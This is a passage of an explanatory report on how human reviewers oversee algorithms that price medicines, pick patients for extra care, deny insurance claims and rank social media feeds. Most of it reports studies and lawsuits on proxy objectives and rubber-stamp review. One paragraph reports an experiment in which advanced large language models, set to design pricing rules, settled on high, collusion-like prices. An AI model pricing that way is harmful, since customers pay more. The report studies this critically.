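At a large Chinese pharmacy chain, giving managers more freedom to set prices lowered revenue and made some medicines more expensive. Headquarters had set prices with the help of sales data. From September to December 2018, it let the managers of ten stores set their own prices for 48 over-the-counter medicines, within limits. The managers knew their local competitors and had a motive to price well, because they earned commission on their store's revenue.

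*Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) compares these medicines with similar ones in the same stores that headquarters still priced. For two months, managers changed little. In November and December they raised the prices of the more expensive medicines by 5.7%, and the number sold fell by 7.5%. The study reports that revenue fell by 28.7%. Those two averages alone would produce a fall of only about 2%, so the finding that revenue fell is more reliable than the exact amount.

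Managers with fewer competitors nearby and those with less experience raised prices the most. They apparently expected customers with few alternatives to pay more, and overestimated how much more. In follow-up laboratory experiments, people recruited online also tended to set prices too high. They did so less when information about demand was already on the screen than when they had to click to see it, which fits Zara's experience that screen layout affects what reviewers pay attention to.

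### What the overrides did for customers

An override that gave up profit for fairness would count as a mistake in all four studies, but some of the results still offer indirect evidence of how customers fared.

Zalando's managers could only lower prices, so shoppers paid less when an override took effect. The overrides also made discounts more similar across countries. In both experiments, prices for the same product varied more between countries once Zalando blocked the managers' discounts. Huelden and colleagues treat the uniform discount as a weakness because it ignores differences in demand, but someone who thinks customers in Vienna and Warsaw should get the same discount would call it a benefit. The managers chose uniform discounts because setting thousands of them separately for each country would have been too much work, not out of fairness.

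The pharmacy managers instead raised prices, especially where customers had fewer shops to choose from, even though their chain presented itself as a low-price retailer that made medicines more accessible. Human discretion therefore doesn't reliably favour customers. Managers who earn commission on revenue have little reason to put accessibility first, even when it is part of the company's stated mission.

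Selective blocking could make it harder for managers to protect anything the proxy leaves out. Suppose an algorithm gives a maternity coat a smaller discount than the ordinary version because pregnant customers have fewer alternatives. If a manager makes the discounts equal, the predicted margin falls, and a filter based on margin blocks the change just as it blocks overrides by managers who misjudged demand. A company could let managers mark such overrides as fairness corrections, which would bypass the filter and go to someone with authority over the objective. It could also require equal discounts for equivalent products, as the British insurance rule does for new and renewing customers.

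Zara's change to the screen could also serve broader goals. Managers paid more attention to revenue once they could compare it with last year's, so a company that cared about keeping customers could show managers how many customers had stopped buying, next to the figure from a year earlier. Zara's results don't show whether managers would act on that number when their bonus depends on revenue.

#### Experiments that measure what customers pay

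Some recent laboratory experiments measure how human involvement affects prices, which is closer to a customer's point of view. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had participants act as competing sellers. In one version, participants could delegate pricing to a self-learning algorithm. In another, they received its recommendations and could override them. Between 45% and 86% delegated, and they did so more readily when they could still override the algorithm.

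Self-learning algorithms can learn to keep prices high when they compete with one another. When people worked with the algorithms, prices were lower than in a comparison group where two people competed without one. Normann and colleagues conclude that human control may make such algorithms more competitive. But the power to override can't be the whole explanation, because prices were also lower in the version without it.

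*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) is less encouraging, and casts doubt on whether keeping people in control will prevent harm. In this experiment, people acting as firm owners chose the rules for their pricing software, and the software's design led them to prices above the competitive level. A strategy of raising and lowering prices in cycles became common only when the software offered it ready-made. The paper therefore suggests that regulators protect sellers from designs that nudge them towards collusion. When large language models designed the rules, the more advanced ones started with high prices and then copied their rival's moves. Their prices were about as high as those in the most effective version with human owners.

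The two experiments used different kinds of software, so their results don't directly contradict each other. They suggest that a person's effect on prices depends heavily on which options the software offers and which it makes easy. The Justice Department had the same concern about RealPage. Both experiments measured the overall price level, not whether some customers pay more than others.

Trust may also depend on whom customers hold responsible for a price. *Who Prices the Beef?*, a set of studies presented in 2025, found that customers forgave a person more easily than an AI for charging too much. The studies compared prices set by people with prices set by AI, and didn't test overrides. They suggest that a company could gain some goodwill by having a person take responsibility for its prices, even if that person never changes one.

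## Choosing patients for extra care: medical cost in place of medical need

Many American health systems run care management programmes that offer patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used program and found that it was biased against Black patients because it predicted medical costs instead of medical needs. They also tested whether the doctors who reviewed its output corrected the bias. They therefore judged reviewers by a goal the software left out, rather than by profit or revenue as in the Zalando and Zara studies.

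### How the software chose patients

The study used a large academic hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a yearly risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race.

The hospital's system automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help after seeing information from their medical records and claims. Only 1.3% of the yearly records ended in enrolment, so even a score in the top 3% did not guarantee a place.

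Software of this kind learns from past cases with known outcomes. The recorded outcome it learns to predict is its training label, so choosing the label amounts to choosing the objective. Here the label was a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Obermeyer (2024) explained in written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that developers used spending because no dataset contains a variable called "future health needs". Under Pan and colleagues' classification, using cost to stand for need is a wrong ontology, because the two are different concepts.

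### How an accurate prediction became a biased one

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar medical costs, so the score showed little racial bias as a forecast of spending. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

The bias arose because the hospital used predicted cost as a measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. The gap was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues accounted for the specific illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can still struggle to get care because of transport, childcare or time off work. The researchers also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that some doctors treat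 them differently.

Suppose each chronic illness leads to $5,000 of care a year for a patient who gets to every appointment, but only $4,000 for one who often can't leave work. With four illnesses, the first patient's care costs $20,000 and the second's costs $16,000. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $20,000, the first patient qualifies with four illnesses but the second needs five, even if both predictions are exactly right.

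At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Leaving race out of the inputs could not prevent this, because the disparity came from the label, which was medical cost.

Comparing average spending alone would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients in the study cost more on average than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540). But they cost only 12% more despite having 58% more active chronic illnesses.

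To see how the gap affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' recorded illnesses, so it measures the size of the disparity, not what a better prediction could achieve.

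### What the doctors' review achieved

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled with those whom four other rules would have chosen. Each rule fills the same share of places, 1.3%:

| Enrolment rule | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, after doctors' decisions | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
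| Random draw among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Sickest patients, by prediction, within each score band | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The random draw takes as many patients from each percentile of the original score as actually enrolled, but picks them by lot. It shows who would have enrolled if nobody had used judgement to choose between patients with similar scores. Doctors' decisions produced a group with a Black share only 0.9 percentage points higher, a difference of about a dozen of the roughly 1,300 enrolments in the data.

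The reported p-value for this difference is 0.8348. If doctors' choices had been no different from a race-blind draw, a gap at least this large would still have appeared about 83% of the time. This doesn't prove that doctors had no effect, but the data give little reason to think they had one. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, which may be generous. Another table in their paper puts the Black share of the programme at 18.2%, which would leave no improvement at all. (The standard errors printed beside the two shares, 0.3 points each, suggest a more precise comparison than the p-value does. The effect is small on either reading.)

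Picking the sickest patients within each score band also keeps the number from each percentile fixed, but another algorithm, which the researchers trained to predict active chronic conditions, chooses the patients. This raises the Black share to 26.9%, so a reviewer could have corrected much of the bias without changing anyone's score. Doctors achieved about a tenth of that improvement.

The last two rules discard the original score and rank everyone again, one by predicted cost and the other by predicted illness. Ranking by predicted illness raises the Black share to 29.2%, almost 11 points above the random draw.

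The final column of the table suggests that the doctors' review also did little for sick patients in general. The people who enrolled had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the data, compared with 3.4% for a random draw. Choosing the sickest patients in each band would have nearly doubled that share.

#### Why this comparison is so useful

Obermeyer and colleagues could estimate what would have happened without the reviewers' judgement, and they measured an outcome much closer to the broader goal than profit or revenue. They could also compare human review of the algorithm's output with a change of its objective, using the same patients. Review raised the share of Black patients among those selected by about one percentage point, and changing the objective raised it by about eleven.

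The comparison is still a simulation, and it ignores some of the restrictions that doctors faced. Eligibility depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had stayed in the same insurance plan, and the researchers could not observe all such factors. If the eligibility rules excluded many Black patients, doctors may have done more to correct the bias than the comparison suggests, and a new label would have achieved less in practice than 29.2%. The random draw also uses the actual number of patients enrolled from each score band. Doctors had influenced those numbers, so the comparison leaves out any correction they made by enrolling more people with lower scores.

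The study did not establish why the review changed so little. Doctors had real authority and knew a good deal about each patient, so they were better placed than most of the reviewers in the pricing cases. But a doctor sees only some of the patients competing for places. If a Black patient with five illnesses and a White patient with four have the same score, they may well have different doctors, neither of whom would notice anything wrong. The system also did not refer patients below the 55th percentile, however ill they were.

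Doctors may also have looked for something other than the number of illnesses, such as whether a patient would use a nurse's help. They can be biased too. At a 2024 hearing, recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), the economist Katherine Baicker argued that a well-tested algorithm can offset a doctor's tendency to judge by recent experience with their own patients.

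### Changing the training label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way, without race as an input, and changed only the label. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and another predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They trained each on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile:

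| Training label | Black share | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the first label and the last, even though all three models predicted one another's outcomes fairly well. A developer who looked only at accuracy might therefore have thought the choice of label hardly mattered.

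Predicting cost was reasonable for a payer, because one purpose of these programmes is to save money and insurance claims record spending reliably. It was also the industry standard. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar tools.

But total cost was probably not the best label even for a payer. Care management mostly prevents emergencies and tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home, so its savings come from avoidable costs. The patients ranked highest by an algorithm trained to predict avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, against 18.7% for one trained on total costs, and a larger share of them were Black. Even an algorithm trained on chronic conditions captured almost as much of the avoidable costs as the one trained on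 total costs. The hospital's financial interest therefore conflicted with fairness to Black patients much less than the choice of total cost suggested.

Counting chronic conditions can also understate need, because records contain only diagnosed illnesses. A patient who rarely sees a doctor can look healthy as well as inexpensive to treat. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how to judge an algorithm's accuracy and fairness with this kind of data, where the true outcome is recorded for only some people. A count of illnesses also doesn't measure who would benefit most from the programme. Health systems assume that the neediest patients would, but a patient can be too ill for a nurse's visits to make much difference.

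#### The manufacturer's trial

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores.

The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the existing inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is strong evidence that the bias in the scores was widespread and that changing the label could remove most of it. But the trial didn't enrol anyone, measure whether patients became healthier, or repeat the comparison with doctors' decisions, which still comes from one hospital.

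### Finding a bad label before patients are affected

Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, sold the algorithm to hospitals as Impact Pro. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) quotes the company's response that its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That was true, but testing how well a system predicts its label doesn't show whether the label is the right objective. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the algorithm, because cost is a well-measured and reliable indicator of how much care people use.

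*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require data on the true goal. A reviewer chooses one or more acceptable outcomes, which a score should predict, and an unacceptable one, which it should not. The reviewer adjusts the score to fit each outcome and compares the prediction errors. The score passes only if it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the unacceptable one, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. In an admissions example, an algorithm passed when the unacceptable outcome was gender but failed when it was race. Failure gives developers a reason to reconsider what they are predicting, but it doesn't prove that the algorithm is invalid.

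A hospital could test a score sold as a measure of need by checking whether it predicts who will be very ill better than it predicts who will be very expensive. An algorithm trained to predict cost would probably fail this test.

Another test can compare labels before anyone trains the final system. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, estimate how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group of patients. If this amount differs between high-risk Black and White patients, the label may be selecting different kinds of people from each group. They tried the test on 1,024 patients, using the same three labels as Obermeyer and colleagues. The amount differed clearly between Black and White patients at high risk of large total costs, but there was no statistically significant difference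 between those at high risk of chronic conditions. The test therefore supported the same label as the 2019 study, using only 3% of the available data. This result can't establish that chronic conditions are the right measure of need, because a label can be wrong for both groups without producing a difference between them.

#### When cost is the only label available

Choosing the inputs carefully can help when nobody has recorded a better label. Suppose two patients both have diabetes and heart failure. One patient's care cost $20,000 last year, while the other missed appointments and had care costing $8,000. Last year's spending improves the forecast of next year's spending, but it may do little to help predict who will be sicker. A system that uses it ranks the second patient lower because they received less care.

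Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove when leaving out an input such as past spending improves a risk score. If, among patients who are alike on all the other inputs, higher past spending goes with higher future costs but equal or lower need, including it makes the score a worse guide to need. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the prediction changes linearly with the input.

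They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital's data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the original to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The extra inputs made the cost forecast more accurate, but at every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

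### What has happened since 2019

New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth in an October 2019 letter to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth defended Impact Pro and said the product used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care. Hospitals could use those measures to find underserved patients, but the measures did not change what the cost score predicted.

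Obermeyer told the Senate hearing in 2024 that he had worked unpaid with the company's technical team to rebuild the algorithm, making it much less biased. He did not know whether the company was selling the new version or the original. He also believed that other cost-predicting algorithms were still in use, and said that none of the companies involved had publicly disavowed them. As part of a remedy, he proposed that developers should not be allowed to sell a product that predicts cost as a measure of "risk" or "need". Hospitals would then at least know what the product was designed to predict. Obermeyer also warned that the bias extends to poorer and rural patients, and to anyone else who has trouble getting care.

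In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) extended the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination to "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, these include software and paper flowcharts, with uses such as assessing patients' health and deciding who is eligible for care. This seems to cover care management scores. Organisations subject to the rule had until May 2025 to comply, but the American College of Radiology warned that changing priorities and a reorganisation at HHS had made enforcement harder to predict. A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but HHS (2026) confirmed the following June that the core protections remained in effect.

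Another change in 2026 may make a biased label harder to challenge. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will no longer use disparate impact, meaning unequal results from a practice that appears neutral, to determine whether discrimination has occurred. The cost algorithm is a clear example of disparate impact, since it never used race and its makers chose the label for an ordinary business reason. State law can be stricter. New York's regulators called the discriminatory results unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not" in the 2019 letter, quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

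## Health insurance claims: doctors who sign off in seconds

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims in batches over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. UnitedHealth, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over software that predicts how long older patients will need nursing care. Both companies say their doctors make the decisions, and courts are now considering what a doctor must do for a decision to count as the doctor's own.

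### How PxDx worked

PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna listed tests and treatments, most of them costing a few hundred dollars, and the diagnoses for which it considered each one justified. Software compared the codes on each claim with the list. It could approve matching claims automatically, but it marked the others for denial and sent them to medical directors, doctors whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed off on these denials without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50.

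The hospital software that chose patients for extra care used cost as a measure of medical need, while PxDx used a pair of codes, which can miss a good reason for a test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim as not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which is what the test was meant to detect. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor considered the individual case and still got it wrong, so more time per file would not have corrected every mistake.

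PxDx also changed which claims were worth denying. Under the usual process, in which a nurse screens a claim before a doctor reviews it, a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014 it was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without review. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If the usual process had cost $200 per denial, Cigna would have spent about $3.6 million to save $2.4 million.

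The presentation that contained this estimate also warned of "a negative customer experience" and higher bills for patients. Cigna added the test anyway. This was a human review of the system's objective, since people were deciding which claims it should deny. They could see the harm and could have prevented it, but they chose to save money.

### What 1.2 seconds can show

ProPublica's figures come from internal Cigna records, including a spreadsheet that listed how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled. Former Cigna doctors said these were counts of denials. Directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

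Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that it reviews these claims after treatment, so a denial doesn't prevent anyone from receiving care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit, Cigna said the figure of 1.2 seconds was inaccurate but didn't give another figure. It also said that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna (2025) has also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

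The table shows how much doctors' time 300,000 claims would take at different speeds, assuming that a full-time doctor works 320 hours in two months:

| Time per claim | Doctor hours | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 2 minutes | 10,000 | 31 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 78 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 156 |

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken about ten years of full-time work.

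If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a ten-minute file review costs $25. Cigna could have paid for that review on each nerve test claim and still saved money. The rest of the process, such as getting records and having a nurse screen them, probably cost more. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the team behind PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors.

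A quick denial can still be correct. If a plan clearly excludes a test for a particular diagnosis, the codes for the test and the diagnosis may be enough to decide the claim, and Muney said PxDx simply identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. But in those cases the doctor adds nothing to the software's decision. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the review time is better evidence than a high agreement rate that the doctors had almost no chance of noticing a wrong denial, though it doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

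### A judge on pushing the button

Customers sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that their plans promised a decision by a medical director but that PxDx had made it instead. Cigna answered that doctors had made the decisions because, by the customers' own account, doctors operated the system.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that even if the law gave Cigna wide discretion to interpret its plans, Cigna could not read a promise that a medical director would decide as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". A California law already allowed only a physician or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd found that the customers had adequately alleged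 a breach of this law too, because doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not oversee the algorithm.

At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way. He also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the customers had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the care. The claims he let proceed were mainly about the review process. The customers could therefore win an order changing how Cigna reviews claims without proving that any particular denial was wrong.

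Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue even that challenge. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a specific letter and that these three had no such letters. The three had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that customers often struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claim. Patients can't easily challenge a weak review if they don't know how their claim was reviewed.

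The case has not reached trial. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026. Both sides proposed that the customers apply by 29 October to represent everyone affected, and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth's predicted length of stay

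The UnitedHealth dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled Americans. After leaving hospital, some patients need weeks of care in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages these stays using software called nH Predict, which estimates how long each patient will stay by comparing them with about six million others in a database.

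UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning a patient's discharge. About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, review continuing stays. They can approve more days but can't deny them, and they refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

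The patients and families suing UnitedHealth allege that the software took the doctors' place. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at the age of 91. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, recounts earlier reporting by the health news outlet STAT on internal naviHealth documents. They set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. (Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive and a critic of the industry.)

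For a predicted stay of 20 days, a 1% margin is less than five hours. If naviHealth measured the target across all of a coordinator's patients, a coordinator with 50 such patients would have ten spare days to share among them, and a single patient who needed two more weeks would use up more than that. The prediction describes how long similar people stayed, which may differ from how long this patient needs. Once managers judge staff by the prediction, matching it becomes a proxy objective for the people who are supposed to exercise judgement.

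The software could affect denials even if every medical director decides independently. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of the next review, though they make the final choice. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, but the software predicts 15 days for one and 25 for the other. If coordinators schedule reviews close to the predicted dates, a doctor will consider ending the first patient's cover about ten days sooner. The doctor may never see either prediction. RealPage's software could similarly influence rents by shaping the situation that the property manager reviewed.

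The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs some of the evidence needed to answer that question. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers records of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, and of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, but not the source code. The staff records may matter more than the code, because they could show whether reviewers had a reason to depart from the prediction. The court later moved several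 deadlines (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), and in August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The court had not yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise.

### Appeals as a form of review

Patients can start a review of the insurer's decision by appealing. They know they have been harmed, have a strong reason to act, and can supply facts that the first reviewer never saw. At the last stage, the reviewer may be independent of the insurer. But appeals take effort, and people who are ill or facing a small bill often give up.

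The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Many people have turned this into the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figures don't support that. Of 100,000 denials, they imply 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and they reveal nothing about the other 99,800 decisions. Very different error rates could produce the same result:

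| Share of all denials that are wrong | Wrong denials appealed | Correct denials appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 of 5,000 (3.6%) | 20 of 95,000 (0.02%) |
| 30% | 180 of 30,000 (0.6%) | 20 of 70,000 (0.03%) |
| 90% | 180 of 90,000 (0.2%) | 20 of 10,000 (0.2%) |

The error rate is 90% only if people with a weak case are as likely to appeal as people with a strong one. People with a strong case are usually more likely to appeal, which would put the true rate below 90%. But the sickest patients may have the strongest cases and the least energy to appeal. The table is also accurate only if every reversal corrects a mistake, and some reversals happen because the patient's doctor sends in a missing document. Other mistakes are corrected late or not at all, as van Terheyden's first appeal shows.

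The 0.2% figure is doubtful. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports that a complaint against Cigna alleges the same percentage, so it may be a general estimate and not a count from either company's records. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of these denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. So nearly 10% of all the denials were reversed. That is a reasonable minimum for the share of denials that were wrong, apart from cases where new documents changed the decision.

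In a letter to Cigna, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also inferred errors from appeals, though more cautiously. She cited a reversal rate of about 80% for denied requests for advance approval. According to ProPublica, she wrote that if Cigna's commercial plans had similar rates, PxDx was probably leaving people to pay for care that their insurance should have covered. The 80% figure is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how often PxDx was wrong.

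Independent doctors could read the full files of a random sample of 400 PxDx denials and estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share that were wrong. At ten minutes a file, this would take about 67 hours, less than the 100 hours that Cigna's doctors apparently spent signing off on all 300,000 denials.

Appeals also put little financial pressure on an insurer to improve its rules. If it denies 100 claims of $350 each, and five patients appeal and win, it pays $1,750 and keeps $33,250, even if all 100 denials were wrong. If an employer funds the plan, the employer keeps the money. Ron Howrigon, another former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that it made financial sense for an insurer to deny everything and see what came back on appeal. A successful appeal reverses one decision but doesn't change the list of approved diagnoses.

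### Laws that require a clinician's decision

California strengthened its rules in January 2025, when SB 1120 took effect. The law bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified clinician must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. This makes it harder to defend a signature given without opening the file. But the law sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases one doctor may decide. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves. The law firm Reed Smith reports that more states are proposing rules on AI in claims review.

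Federal rules for Medicare Advantage are similar. Since 2024, insurers have had to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has said that a predicted length of stay alone can't justify ending nursing care. UnitedHealth says it never used nH Predict that way.

There is little direct evidence on whether such requirements reduce denials. In the Cigna case, Drozd reasoned that requiring a clinician's review makes it likely that insurers will pay more claims, but he based this on the customers' allegations, not on data. At UnitedHealth, however, the denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to a 2024 Senate investigation cited by the Minnesota court. UnitedHealth says that a physician made every one of naviHealth's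 denials on medical grounds. Denials can therefore rise sharply even when a doctor makes the final decision, although this doesn't prove that the software caused the increase, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures.

Traditional Medicare has rarely required advance approval, but a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is expanding its use. Since January 2026, technology companies have used AI in six states to help screen requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to overuse, including skin substitutes and some knee operations. Only a licensed clinician can deny a request. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending their reviews prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work.

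Suppose a company's share is 10% and a treatment costs $8,000. A denial that stands earns the company $800, while an approval earns it nothing. Fifteen minutes of a clinician's time, at $150 an hour, costs less than $40. Unlike Cigna with its small claims, the company can easily afford a proper review, but it has a financial incentive to deny. The quality adjustment weakens that incentive, as does a doctor's right to resubmit a failed request with more evidence. The RealPage settlement addressed a similar conflict more firmly by banning bonuses for staff who got recommendations accepted.

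CMS can compare spending and denials in the six states with those elsewhere, but that won't isolate the clinicians' contribution, because every company in the pilot has to use clinicians. To measure it, CMS would need a record of what the software recommended before the clinician saw each case, and independent doctors to check a random sample of approvals and denials.

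## Social media feeds: engagement in place of what users value

A social media feed is a list of posts that software ranks separately for each user, mostly by how likely that user is to react to them. Like health insurers, social media companies employ people to check individual decisions, in this case moderators who remove posts. Some companies also employ researchers who study how the ranking affects users. Documents leaked in 2021 showed what Facebook's researchers had learned about a major 2018 change to its ranking, which fixes they proposed, and why the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, resisted one of them.

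### How software ranks a feed

For each post it could show, the software predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

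The weights in this example are points that Facebook adopted in 2018. The posts and probabilities are invented:

| Action | Weight | Friend's holiday photos | Post insulting a political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 8% | 10% |
| Substantial comment | 30 | 2% | 6% |
| **Total score** | | **1.30** | **2.35** |

The user is six times as likely to like the photos, but the insult comes first because it is more likely to draw a comment. The user might say, if asked, that they want more posts like the photos and fewer like the insult, but the score has no term for that preference.

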